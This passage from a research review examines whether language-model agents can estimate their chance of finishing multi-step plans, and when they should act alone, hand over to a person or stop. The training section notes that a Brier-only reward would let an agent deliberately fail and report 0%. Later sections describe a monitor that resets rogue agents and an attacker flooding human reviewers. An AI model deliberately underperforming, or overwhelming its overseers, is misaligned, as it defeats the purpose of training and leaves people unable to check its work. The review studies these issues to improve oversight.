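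The separate calls also focused the model on the evidence for one claim at a time, which may have improved its judgments. To isolate the effect of the combining rule, the researchers applied different rules to the same ratings. The table shows the ECE for each rule on office workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym) and software problems (SWE-smith).

| Rule | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ratings | 0.51 | 0.25 |
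| Lowest rating | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Product of the ratings | 0.13 | 0.11 |

With the judgments held fixed, the choice of rule for combining them made a large difference. The model's direct estimates were about as badly calibrated as an average of those judgments.

However, multiplying lowers every estimate, so it can improve an overconfident model's calibration even when the ratings are wrong. When three language models checked Qwen's claims for EnterpriseOps-Gym, they found only 42% to 64% of them necessary for success. Each unnecessary claim lowers the product, which may have compensated for claims that Qwen overrated. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the product was too low, averaging 15% on EnterpriseOps-Gym runs, of which 39% succeeded. The model's direct estimates were far too high, with an ECE of 0.58.

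Theron's results suggest that the error lies mainly in the estimates for individual steps, while those of King and colleagues suggest that it lies mainly in combining them. This may be because Theron's models rated their own steps immediately after writing them, whereas King and colleagues used a stronger model that had not done the work and could examine the evidence for each claim. Both errors occur, but neither experiment shows how large they are when an agent estimates its chances of success before starting.

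### What might cause the overestimates?

One proposed cause of overconfidence is training that rewards confident answers. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on newly generated yes-or-no reasoning questions. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points. People given a sample of the same questions expected to be right 70% of the time and were right 66% of the time, so the models cannot simply have copied people's level of overconfidence on such questions. The paper blames training that rewards fluency over accuracy, but it compared only finished models. Testing this explanation would require measuring the same model before and after the relevant training.

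These results also suggest that agents may be most overconfident on the riskiest steps. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. If this holds for the steps of a plan, an agent will lower its confidence far too little on difficult steps, which largely determine whether the plan succeeds.

A plan may also seem likely to work because it reads well, as in the dark-mode example from Kaddour and colleagues, but the models in that study were already overconfident before there was any patch to read. King and colleagues found that showing a model the separate claims and evidence barely improved its single estimate, reducing ECE from 0.38 to 0.35. We would expect this if the model relied on an overall impression, but the result doesn't show that the impression came from how plausible the work looked.

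Agents can also fail to foresee some steps. If a plan has ten foreseen steps and five unforeseen ones, each with a 95% chance of success, the agent will put the plan's chance of success at 60% when it is really 46%, even though it judged every listed step correctly and multiplied correctly. Someone who checked only the listed steps might mistake the 14-point gap for negative dependence.

There is some evidence that models omit parts of a task. The earlier study of agents' budgets found that agents usually underestimated the remaining work. The models that checked King and colleagues' claims rated Qwen's lists of requirements complete in 67% to 82% of checks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 92% to 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol's. The lists contained requirements for success, not actions, but an agent that misses a requirement will probably also miss the work needed to meet it.

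Changes of plan have the opposite effect, because multiplying every stated confidence, including low ones for abandoned searches, would make success look too unlikely. In Li and colleagues' study of web-searching agents, confidence stated before an agent's last change of direction barely correlated with the final result (below 0.15). Five steps after the change, the correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5. The researchers tried six ways to summarise confidence over a run, including the average and the minimum but not the product. At the end of a run, none did better than the last stated confidence alone.

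### When every step works and the plan still fails

A plan can also fail because it was infeasible from the start. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*, call the underlying mistake "epistemic miscalibration in planning". An agent makes this mistake when it judges a plan feasible based on what it knows so far, but the plan could not work given all the facts. For example, an agent might search several databases correctly and get valid responses from each, but never find the evidence it needs because none of them contains it.

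If each search counts as a success when it returns a valid response, every step succeeds and the product of their probabilities can be close to 100%, even when the goal is unreachable. Under the survival convention, a step succeeds only if the goal is still reachable, so the same plan has failed from the start. The product leaves out the chance that the plan is feasible. If that chance is 70%, and the steps would all succeed in 60% of feasible cases, the plan has a 42% chance of success.

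The mistake is hard to notice because nothing visibly goes wrong during such a run. Wang and colleagues therefore built a system of three agents with different memories. The planner's memory holds attempts that did not achieve the plan's intended result, the second agent's holds those that did, and the third's holds both. Each agent rates several candidate plans and predicts how the others would rate them, and the system favors plans whose ratings stay stable. This raised success by an average of 9.75% over six benchmarks. The gain is consistent with planners misjudging feasibility, but the evidence is indirect because a system can choose better plans without correctly estimating their chances of success.

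### Is better information present but unused?

A model might also have the information it needs but not act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested for this in a simple grid world where an agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b make 3,194 decisions. To estimate what the model believed, they trained small classifiers on its internal activity to predict its position and whether it had the key. They inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it chose.

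The "belief-action gap" is the value an agent gives up by not choosing the best move according to its estimated beliefs. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Yet the classifiers could read the model's exact position only 13.1% of the time after reasoning, down from 34.8%. The moves therefore seem to have improved without a clearer picture of the grid. The researchers describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

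Changes in the model's preferred move also rarely followed changes in what it reported. Okcu and colleagues recorded 682 changes of preferred move during the model's reasoning. Any of six reports about the current position went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of them. The model switched from a good move to a bad one in 161 cases, and all six reports stayed correct in 66 of those.

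The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the inferred values, which predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, with four moves to choose from. The values were also fitted separately for the two stages, so part of the fall may reflect a better fit. The wall cases do not depend on these values, but there are only three of them.

Knowing where a wall is also differs from knowing the chance that a plan will succeed. King and colleagues' results are closer to the question, because their model expressed doubts about individual claims that its single estimate did not reflect. Theron's smaller models lacked similarly useful doubts, since their confidence in a step was little or no better than chance at separating mistakes from sound reasoning (AUROC 0.50 to 0.56, comparing steps at the same position). But they could use doubt that was supplied to them.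 When Theron replaced the confidence figures at a mistaken step with 10%, Phi-4 went on to solve the problem in 24.5% of attempts, compared with 2.0% when the figures were 95%.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could test this more directly by asking an agent, before it starts, to estimate its chance of completing each step and the whole plan, then running the same tasks many times. They could adapt a prompt in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) for getting a model's confidence in each step and in its final answer. Because several actions may be right at the same point, as Hathidara notes, the steps should be milestones that a program can check, such as a record existing in a database. The agent would estimate its chance of reaching each milestone given that it had reached the earlier ones. If each chance were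 90%, about 77 of 200 runs would complete the first nine of ten steps, enough for a rough estimate of the success rate on the tenth.

The researchers would also need to vary how they ask. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asks models about two events and their conjunction either in separate calls or all at once. Separate calls add random variation, while a single call lets the model see that the answers should fit together. An experiment on plans should use both, along with these changes:

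| Change to the experiment | Result that would identify a cause |
|---|---|
| Give the agent the true conditional success rate of each step | The plan estimate stays too high, so the agent is not combining the rates |
| Ask for the steps before the plan | The plan estimate falls, so the agent was not fully considering the steps |
| Add milestones that the agent left out | The plan estimate falls, so the agent had overlooked some of the work |
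| Allow or forbid retries | The estimate changes more or less than real success does, so the agent misjudges recovery |
| Rewrite the plan more fluently without changing its content | The estimate rises, so the agent is judging how the plan reads |

In the ten-step example with independent steps, an agent that lowers its estimate from 85% to 35% when given each step's true success rate mainly needs better information about the steps. If it still states 85%, it first needs to learn to combine those rates into an estimate for the whole plan.

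## Which methods give better estimates for a whole plan?

A method can improve an agent's estimates by bringing them closer to the real success rate (calibration) or by separating the plans that will work from those that won't (discrimination). Many methods improve calibration much more than discrimination. Some need only the text of a run, while others need the model's internal activity or hundreds of past runs with known outcomes.

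### Four rules for combining step scores

Suppose an agent takes five steps and rates its chances of success at 95%, 90%, 60%, 90% and 95%. It then takes ten more steps, rating each at 95%. The table shows the estimates that four simple rules give for the whole run.

| Rule | After 5 steps | After 15 steps | When the rule is exact, if the ratings are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 44% | 26% | each rating assumes that all earlier steps succeeded, and failures are final |
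| Minimum | 60% | 60% | every run that fails anywhere also fails at the weakest step |
| Average | 86% | 92% | all steps have the same rating and succeed or fail together |
| Last step | 95% | 95% | the last rating already covers the whole run |

The average of the step ratings rises as the run gets longer, although adding steps can't make it more likely that every step succeeds. Whether the last-step rule works depends on what the agent was asked to rate. If it rated only its latest action, the rule leaves out the doubtful third step, but if it rated the whole task, the ratings don't need to be combined.

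Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) prove in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that, for independent steps, the product of the step confidences is never higher than the lowest one, which is never higher than the last. They use this to explain why confidence at the end of a run can be too high.

In a test on agents, the minimum did slightly better than the average and the last step. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, applied these three rules, but not the product, to ALFWorld's household tasks and WebShop's simulated shopping. They also tested an agent that noted its confidence and the reasons for any doubt at every step, and kept these notes in the text it read at later steps. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

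| Rule | ALFWorld, ordinary agent | ALFWorld, doubts kept | WebShop, ordinary agent | WebShop, doubts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.306 | 0.109 | 0.335 | 0.185 |
| Average | 0.286 | 0.160 | 0.342 | 0.221 |
| Minimum | 0.255 | 0.104 | 0.329 | 0.138 |

Keeping the doubts helped far more than changing the rule. The Brier score, which also reflects discrimination, improved less, falling with the minimum rule from 0.236 to 0.217 on ALFWorld and from 0.298 to 0.268 on WebShop. The notes can also change what the agent does, so some of the improvement may come from a different success rate rather than better judgment.

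The evidence on averaging token probabilities is mixed. *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) reports that averaging over a whole solution, instead of using only the end, reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.19 to 0.14 on maths problems and from 0.21 to 0.13 on a second set of reasoning problems. On three sets of questions that Zhang, Xiong and Wu gave to agents, the two methods differed by at most 0.01.

Multiplying the steps' ratings together gave the best estimates in King and colleagues' comparison, described earlier. But no rule for combining ratings can correct bad ones, and in Lin and colleagues' chains of maths questions the product was twice the real success rate.

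### Passing uncertainty from step to step

Some methods weight the steps, on the theory that doubt matters more at some points than at others. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, calculate each step's uncertainty U from its token probabilities and multiply it by a weight W, which should be larger when the agent seems to have lost its way. For N steps, the score is

√( ((W₁U₁)² + … + (W_N U_N)²) / N )

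To set the weights, a program measures how far the agent's work has drifted from the question and how poorly each result fits the action that produced it. A statistical model trained on examples labelled by people then uses these measurements to infer whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, SAUP reached an AUROC of 0.787 with Llama 3 8B. The best method that used only the final step reached 0.599, and SAUP's formula without weights reached 0.584. The weights therefore produced nearly all of the gain on StrategyQA. But on HotpotQA with GPT-4o, SAUP scored 0.778, slightly below the 0.781 for a plain average.

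*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) separates the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty the step inherits from earlier ones. For example, an agent might pick one of two databases and then write a query. If it is equally likely to pick either database, its query is hard to predict in advance, even if it always writes the same query for a given database. The query inherits that part of its uncertainty from the choice of database.

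UProp estimates inherited uncertainty from ten sampled runs, because measuring it exactly would require exploring every possible series of choices. At each step, it samples ten possible decisions, follows one, and checks how similar the others are to it. If the decisions are nearly identical, the next step inherits little uncertainty.

UProp's AUROC, averaged over five models, was 0.771 on Linux operating system tasks, compared with 0.748 for the best baseline, which averaged uncertainty across the steps. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. The gains are small, and the baselines used the same samples. Leaving out inherited uncertainty lowered UProp's AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points.

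Neither SAUP nor UProp calculates the probability that every step succeeds. If every step has the same weighted uncertainty, SAUP gives the same score to a run of five steps and a run of fifty. UProp also corrects for length so that runs of different lengths can be compared. Its score for one run simplifies to a weighted average of each step's own uncertainty, I, with weights 1 + E/I, where E is the uncertainty the step inherits. If every step has the same I, fifty steps again score the same as five. These scores can help rank runs, but turning them into probabilities of success requires records of how past runs ended.

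### Learning from complete runs

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), the method that Zhang, Xiong and Wu propose, learns from those records directly. It turns the token probabilities of a finished run into 48 numbers, called features:

- 19 describe how confidence changes between steps, such as the largest drop.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how much the token probabilities vary within steps.
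- 5 describe the run's shape, such as its number of steps and tokens per step.

A logistic regression then estimates the probability of success as 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The researchers fitted the weights to runs with known outcomes. One version uses all 48 features, and a reduced version drops those that add little. The table gives the reduced version's results with GPT-4.1 on runs not used for fitting.

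| Benchmark | Tasks | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | factual questions | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| HotpotQA | questions that combine documents | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.729 |
| StrategyQA | questions with implicit steps | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.665 |
| MATH500 | competition maths | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.816 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions in many subjects | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.749 |
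| HLE | very hard expert questions | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| GAIA | tasks for a general assistant | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

The agents could use tools on all eight benchmarks, but only GAIA regularly requires long plans, and HTC's calibration was worst there. HTC still did much better on GAIA than confidence based on the last step's tokens, which had an ECE of 0.382 and an AUROC of 0.607.

HTC improved calibration most on HLE, but it was only slightly better than the agent's stated confidence at separating successful runs from failed ones. ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, while AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Judging from the scores, about a tenth of the runs probably succeeded. If so, always answering 10% would match HTC's Brier score of about 0.090, which means HTC had mostly learned that success was rare.

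HTC's advantage over temperature scaling, a simpler correction, was also uneven. Temperature scaling usually divides the log-odds of every estimate by one number, which can pull an overconfident estimate down towards 50% but never below it. If a tenth of runs succeed and nearly all the estimates start above 50%, the error will stay near 40 points even with the best choice of number, and the ECE after temperature scaling was indeed about 0.43. HTC can move estimates below 50% because its formula includes a constant. On SimpleQA, where this limit mattered less, temperature scaling of last-step confidence had an ECE of 0.071, almost the same as HTC's, but HTC discriminated better, with an AUROC of 0.752 against 0.698.

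HTC's AUROC rose to 0.843 on 3,446 runs pooled from the seven benchmarks other than GAIA, higher than on any single benchmark. Part of that must come from distinguishing between benchmarks, since some are much easier than others. The five features describing a run's shape reached 0.783 by themselves.

### Reading the model's internal activity

HTC uses only the probabilities of the tokens a model produced. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested two methods that use the long list of numbers the model computes internally for each token before choosing the next.

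Latent Trajectory Dynamics describes how this internal state moves during a run. Its 28 features include how far the state shifts between reasoning, acting and reading the result, and whether it moves steadily or wanders. The Action Representation Probe uses the state itself, averaging its values at the end of each action over the run and compressing the average to 64 numbers. It leaves out the final "submit" command, which might reveal the outcome. Both methods then fit a logistic regression to runs with known outcomes.

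Three small open models worked on 200 Bash tasks, 1,014 SQL tasks and 971 Python tasks, with at most ten turns each. Programs checked the results. The table gives the AUROC for both methods, for HTC's features and for a calibrated average of the token probabilities.

| Model and task | Success rate | Token average | HTC | Latent dynamics | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
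| Qwen 14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
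| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The action probe was best in eight of the nine cases, which suggests that a model's internal activity contains information about success that its token probabilities don't. Latent dynamics beat HTC in only five of them. Even the probe's advantage was moderate in absolute terms. On Qwen 14B's Python tasks, its Brier score was 0.216, compared with 0.250 for always predicting the success rate.

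Mammen and colleagues point out that the probe would add almost no computation during a run, because it uses numbers the model already produces. But they tested it on completed runs, so it is unclear how early in a run the probe could detect a coming failure. The probe also requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of most commercial models don't have.

On DeepSeek's Bash tasks, the token average behaved much like the base-rate forecaster described earlier. Its ECE was 0.006, far better than any other method's. But its AUROC was slightly below chance, and its Brier score of 0.175 was no better than always answering 22.5%.

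### Asking for faults instead of approval

Changing the prompt is much easier than training a probe. Kaddour and colleagues found that an agent reviewing a finished patch for a software task was usually far too confident. They tried telling it to look for bugs, missed cases and other problems before estimating the chance of success.

In one task, a patch meant to make a library website return a new identifier failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and given it an 85% chance of success. The fault-finding reviewer had followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier from the output, and given the patch a 25% chance.

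| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, fault-finding | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, fault-finding | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Fall in estimate for patches that worked | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Fall in estimate for patches that failed | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

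All three models became better calibrated. But GPT lowered its estimates by about the same amount whether or not the patch worked, so searching for faults did not make it better at telling working patches from failing ones. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for patches that failed, as expected if they were finding real bugs, but there were so few successful patches that the differences could be due to chance.

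Anyone with records of past outcomes can get an improvement like GPT's without a new prompt. Platt scaling replaces the log-odds of each estimate with a × log-odds + b, choosing a and b to fit known results. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews of 100 tasks, it reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The success rate in a new set of 100 would typically differ by about five points by chance, so the error on new tasks would be larger, though probably still far below 0.30.

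Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order as long as a is positive, so GPT's AUROC would stay at 0.58. This suggests giving more weight to discrimination when records of outcomes are available, because recalibration can remove most of the bias afterwards. Without such records, fault-finding at least reduces the overconfidence, although it cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

The same study also combined GPT's estimates from before and after the work. Taking the lower of the two gave an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.57. Taking the higher gave an ECE of 0.44, the worst of any method tried on GPT, but an AUROC of 0.68, the best. Someone who could recalibrate the estimates might therefore prefer the higher one, though 35 successes are too few to be sure that it ranks tasks better.

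### Training agents to give better estimates

Training can reward an agent for accurate confidence, but it needs to reward success as well. If training used only a penalty equal to the Brier score, an agent that correctly stated a 40% chance of success would lose 0.24 points per task on average, while one that failed on purpose and stated 0% would lose nothing. Adding one point for each success removes the incentive to fail. An agent that correctly states its success probability p then has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p², which is highest when the agent always succeeds.

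Hathidara trained an agent on household tasks to state at each turn how likely it was to finish the episode. By default, half the reward was for choosing the expected action, 20% for using the right format and 30% for calibration. The stated chances were scored on a ranking measure where constant confidence gets 0.5, as it does on AUROC. Training on the task alone reached about 0.56, and a run that gave calibration more weight than the default reached 0.845.

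That result depended heavily on the details. Another version of the training also rewarded the agent for spreading out its estimates, and it scored only 0.663 and 0.676, though Hathidara evaluated it differently. In three runs with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, the agent ended up stating the same confidence every time.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) also reports that rewarding tool-using agents for both accuracy and calibration made them much better calibrated while keeping their accuracy competitive. Its preliminary study found that the effect on calibration depends on the tool, so an agent trained to estimate its confidence with one set of tools may need more training when the tools change.

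### Using past results and trial runs

An operator can also estimate a plan's chance of success from the outcomes of similar cases instead of asking the agent. In Lin and colleagues' household tasks, a formula that used only the step number and the outcomes of earlier runs predicted success better than the agents did.

Trial runs of the same task can be even more informative. In the earlier GPT-5 example, the agent always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on another third, and has a 50% chance on the rest. Bayes' rule gives the following estimates for its next attempt at a task.

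| Trial runs so far | Chance that the next run succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One failure | 17% |
| One success | 83% |
| Three successes | 94% |

A single trial lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.14. The reduction is this large because most of the uncertainty is about which kind of task this is, and one run nearly resolves that. If every task had a true 50% chance of success, a trial would not improve the operator's estimate.

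Trials need a safe copy of the environment, since an agent can't send a trial email to a real customer. They also need a way to check the result. Without one, an operator can measure only how much the runs agree, as UProp does, and runs can agree because the agent makes the same mistake every time.

### What is available when the estimate is needed

Someone deciding whether to start a long task needs an estimate before the work begins, which most of these methods can't provide.

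| Method | Known outcomes needed | Access to the model | Earliest estimate in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining stated confidences | none | text | during the run |
| SAUP | labelled steps | token probabilities | after the run |
| UProp | none | token probabilities from many samples | after the sampled runs |
| HTC | past runs | token probabilities | after the run |
| Activation probes | past runs | internal activity | after the run |
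| Fault-finding | none | text | after the run |
| Platt scaling | past runs | text | whenever the agent gives an estimate |
| Calibration training | training runs | ability to train the model | during the run |
| Trial runs | checked trials | text | before the real attempt |

Most of the methods also depend on labelled runs, which are hard to collect for the tasks where a good estimate matters most. A program can check thousands of short SQL queries, but GAIA's validation set has only 165 tasks. Labelled runs are even scarcer for late steps. If 5% of the remaining runs end at each step, only 38 of 500 will continue past step 50, and even a simple success rate based on 38 runs has a margin of error of about 16 points.

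A calibrator fitted to labels from one task sometimes works on another. When Zhang and colleagues fitted HTC to SimpleQA and applied it to HotpotQA, a similar set of questions, its ECE was 0.070, slightly better than the 0.082 from fitting it to HotpotQA itself. On GPQA's science questions, the same calibrator had an ECE of 0.304, compared with 0.102 for one fitted to GPQA. A calibrator fitted to MMLU-Pro and applied to HLE had an ECE of 0.504, compared with 0.031 for one fitted to HLE. It ranked the runs equally well (both had an AUROC of 0.645) but greatly overestimated their chances of success.

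Fitting HTC to seven benchmarks together gave an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, better than the 0.142 from fitting it only to GAIA's few runs. But its Brier score on GAIA was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Under certain assumptions, conformal prediction can add guarantees about error rates to such scores, but it can't add information the scores lack.

The MMLU-Pro example suggests that estimates for a new kind of task need fewer labelled runs if we keep the ranking learned from other tasks and correct only the average predicted success rate. A hundred labelled runs are enough to estimate a success rate to within about ten percentage points, but learning to predict which runs will fail takes many more.

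## When should an agent act alone, given its estimate?

Suppose a plan gains G if it succeeds, loses L if it fails, and has a probability p of succeeding. Attempting it is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. If not attempting it is worth nothing, the agent should go ahead only when

p > L / (G + L)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. The table also shows how reliable each step must be for a plan of twenty independent steps to reach the threshold.

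| Loss from failure | Threshold for the plan | Success needed per step |
|---|---|---|
| G/3 | 25% | 93.3% |
| G | 50% | 96.6% |
| 3G | 75% | 98.6% |
| 9G | 90% | 99.5% |
| 99G | 99% | 99.95% |

An overconfident agent can lose heavily by following this rule. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gave its finished patches a 77% chance of working on average, but only 22% worked. If failure loses 3G, an agent that gives every plan a 77% chance will attempt them all, expecting to gain 0.77G − 0.23 × 3G = 0.08G per attempt. If only 22% succeed, it will lose 2.12G per attempt on average (0.22G − 0.78 × 3G = −2.12G).

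The agent's overconfidence leads to a wrong decision only when L is between 0.28G and 3.35G. Below that range, these plans are worth attempting even with a 22% chance of success. Above it, the agent will decline them even though it believes the chance is 77%.

### Do models follow the rule?

Barkan and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which models chose whether to accept contracts for short Python tasks. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, so the threshold for accepting was a 50% chance of success. Each run offered nine contracts, one at a time. The model stated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined it. It could see its earlier decisions, programs and results, and the instructions warned that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence.

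The researchers used 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. From these they built nine-task sequences covering all 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, with small changes for two models released later. Half the contracts were therefore solvable, so a model that accepted or declined them all would make no profit on average. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

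Every model remained overconfident, with an average stated chance of success above 50% even after repeated failures. But some learned to decline more often. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its offers, and its profits had risen. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, while the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero.

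Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer contracts, because the models became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Declining contracts at random would not have helped, but the successful models could already tell the tasks apart somewhat, and they learned to use that ability when choosing contracts. For example, a model that accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones takes half of all contracts and earns an average of 20 cents per offer.

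The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. For each level of profit so far, Barkan and colleagues found the stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions. The models were also risk averse, meaning they required better than even odds for an even bet. This explains how a modest fall in Sonnet 3.5's stated probabilities could greatly reduce the number of contracts it accepted. The researchers conclude that the models' poor decisions came from their probability estimates, not from how they used those estimates.

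That conclusion is plausible, but the test was not very demanding. Each model wrote its probability and its decision in the same short answer, so it may have chosen one to fit the other. A high threshold could also come from a model discounting its own estimates rather than from risk aversion. The tasks took only one step, and the researchers suggest repeating the experiment with longer ones.

### Decide before the step that can't be undone

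An agent can often stop partway through a plan, but the basic rule treats the plan as a single all-or-nothing choice. Lin and colleagues note that opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, while sending an email to the wrong person is not. Whether a plan is worth starting can depend on the order of its reversible and irreversible steps.

Take the plan of twenty independent steps, each 95% likely to succeed, where failure loses 3G. If the first step is irreversible, the agent has to commit when its chance of success is 36%, well below the threshold. Now suppose that only the last step is irreversible, and that the agent notices any earlier failure and loses nothing by stopping. It can start work and wait to commit until the first nineteen steps have succeeded, when its chance of success is 95%. It reaches that point in 38% of runs, and committing is then worth 0.95G − 0.05 × 3G = 0.80G, so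 the whole plan is worth about 0.30G.

Waiting can therefore give an agent better evidence, but Lin and colleagues point out that help is most valuable before an irreversible action. An agent should check its estimate just before such an action, even if it has been confident throughout. The calculation also depends on noticing failures, but agents often miss them.

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) built this distinction into a monitor for groups of agents. The monitor estimated the chance of success from how uncertain an agent was about its next action, and reset the group when that chance fell below a threshold. In a detective game, the agents had done nothing but share information, so the monitor could restart the whole game. In a fishing simulation, it could not return fish the agents had already caught, so it restarted only the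 latest discussion. Performance improved by up to 17.4% in the game and 20% in the simulation.

People can also catch errors at different points. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes setting an agent's task and permissions before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing the results afterwards. An audit may be enough for a draft report, but it comes too late for an email, which needs a restriction or check before the agent sends it.

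### The cost of asking

If a person can take over, the agent can act alone, ask, or stop. Suppose the person would succeed 95% of the time, asking loses 0.2G in time and delay, and failure loses 3G. Asking is then worth 0.95G − 0.05 × 3G − 0.2G = 0.60G. Acting alone is worth more only if the agent's own chance of success is above 90%. The option to ask therefore raises the threshold for acting alone from 75% to 90%, and below 90% the agent should ask instead of stopping.

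These figures change if the agent asks too often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers get tired and that too many requests can make a system less safe. It also warns that an attacker could flood reviewers with requests. In the example, if fatigue reduces the person's success rate from 95% to 80%, the expected value of asking falls to zero (0.80G − 0.20 × 3G − 0.2G = 0). The agent should then act alone if its estimate is above 75% and otherwise stop.

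### Equal risks can call for different actions

An agent's chance of failure shows what is likely to happen if it continues, but not whether anything else would work better. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the advantage of an intervention i at a point h in a run as

τᵢ(h) = Qᵢ(h) − Q_continue(h)

where Q is the expected value of each choice from that point on, including its costs. An intervention is better than continuing when its advantage is positive. If several are available, the agent or its monitor should choose the one with the highest Q.

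Suppose two agents are searching a database, and each has an 82% chance of failing if it continues. The first has misunderstood how the database is organised, and a stronger model would succeed 90% of the time. The second is looking for a record that almost certainly doesn't exist, so the stronger model would succeed 5% of the time. As before, failing loses 3G, and handing over loses 0.2G.

| | Misunderstood database | Missing record |
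|---|---|---|
| Value of continuing | −2.28G | −2.28G |
| Value of handing over | 0.40G | −3.00G |
| Value of stopping | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of handing over | 2.68G | −0.72G |
| Best action | hand over | stop |

Any rule based only on the 82% must treat these cases alike, so it will get at least one wrong. Recalibration doesn't help, because both cases will still have the same number. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on the score did not improve.

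To measure what each choice would achieve, the researchers replayed runs of ALFWorld's household tasks up to a chosen point, then separately tried continuing, handing over to an expert and stopping. Among points with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and stopping in 48%. They then trained two predictors of the same kind on the same information, one to predict failure and the other to predict the value of handing over. Regret, the average value lost by not making the best choice, was 0.513 with the failure predictor and 0.094 with the handover predictor.

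The expert in that test was close to ideal, so Zhang and colleagues also tried handing over to GPT-5.4 on 300 new tasks.

| Rule | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Choose by the predicted value of each action | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The second rule completed more tasks with fewer handovers. However, the scoring subtracted as much for a failure as it added for a success, and the rule scored only 0.03 higher than stopping immediately on every task. The researchers could not tell how much of its lead over the first rule came from better handovers and how much from stopping at the right time. The gains were also much smaller in a science simulation and on two sets of reasoning questions, and one of these gains was indistinguishable from zero.

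Intervening can also ruin runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, describe this with three rates. Let f be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it disrupts. The success rate changes by

f × r − (1 − f) × d

so intervention helps only if f > d/(r + d). In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a benefit, and in the full test the best method raised success by 2.8 points. If the agent had failed only 40% of the time, the same rates would have lowered its success by 29 points.

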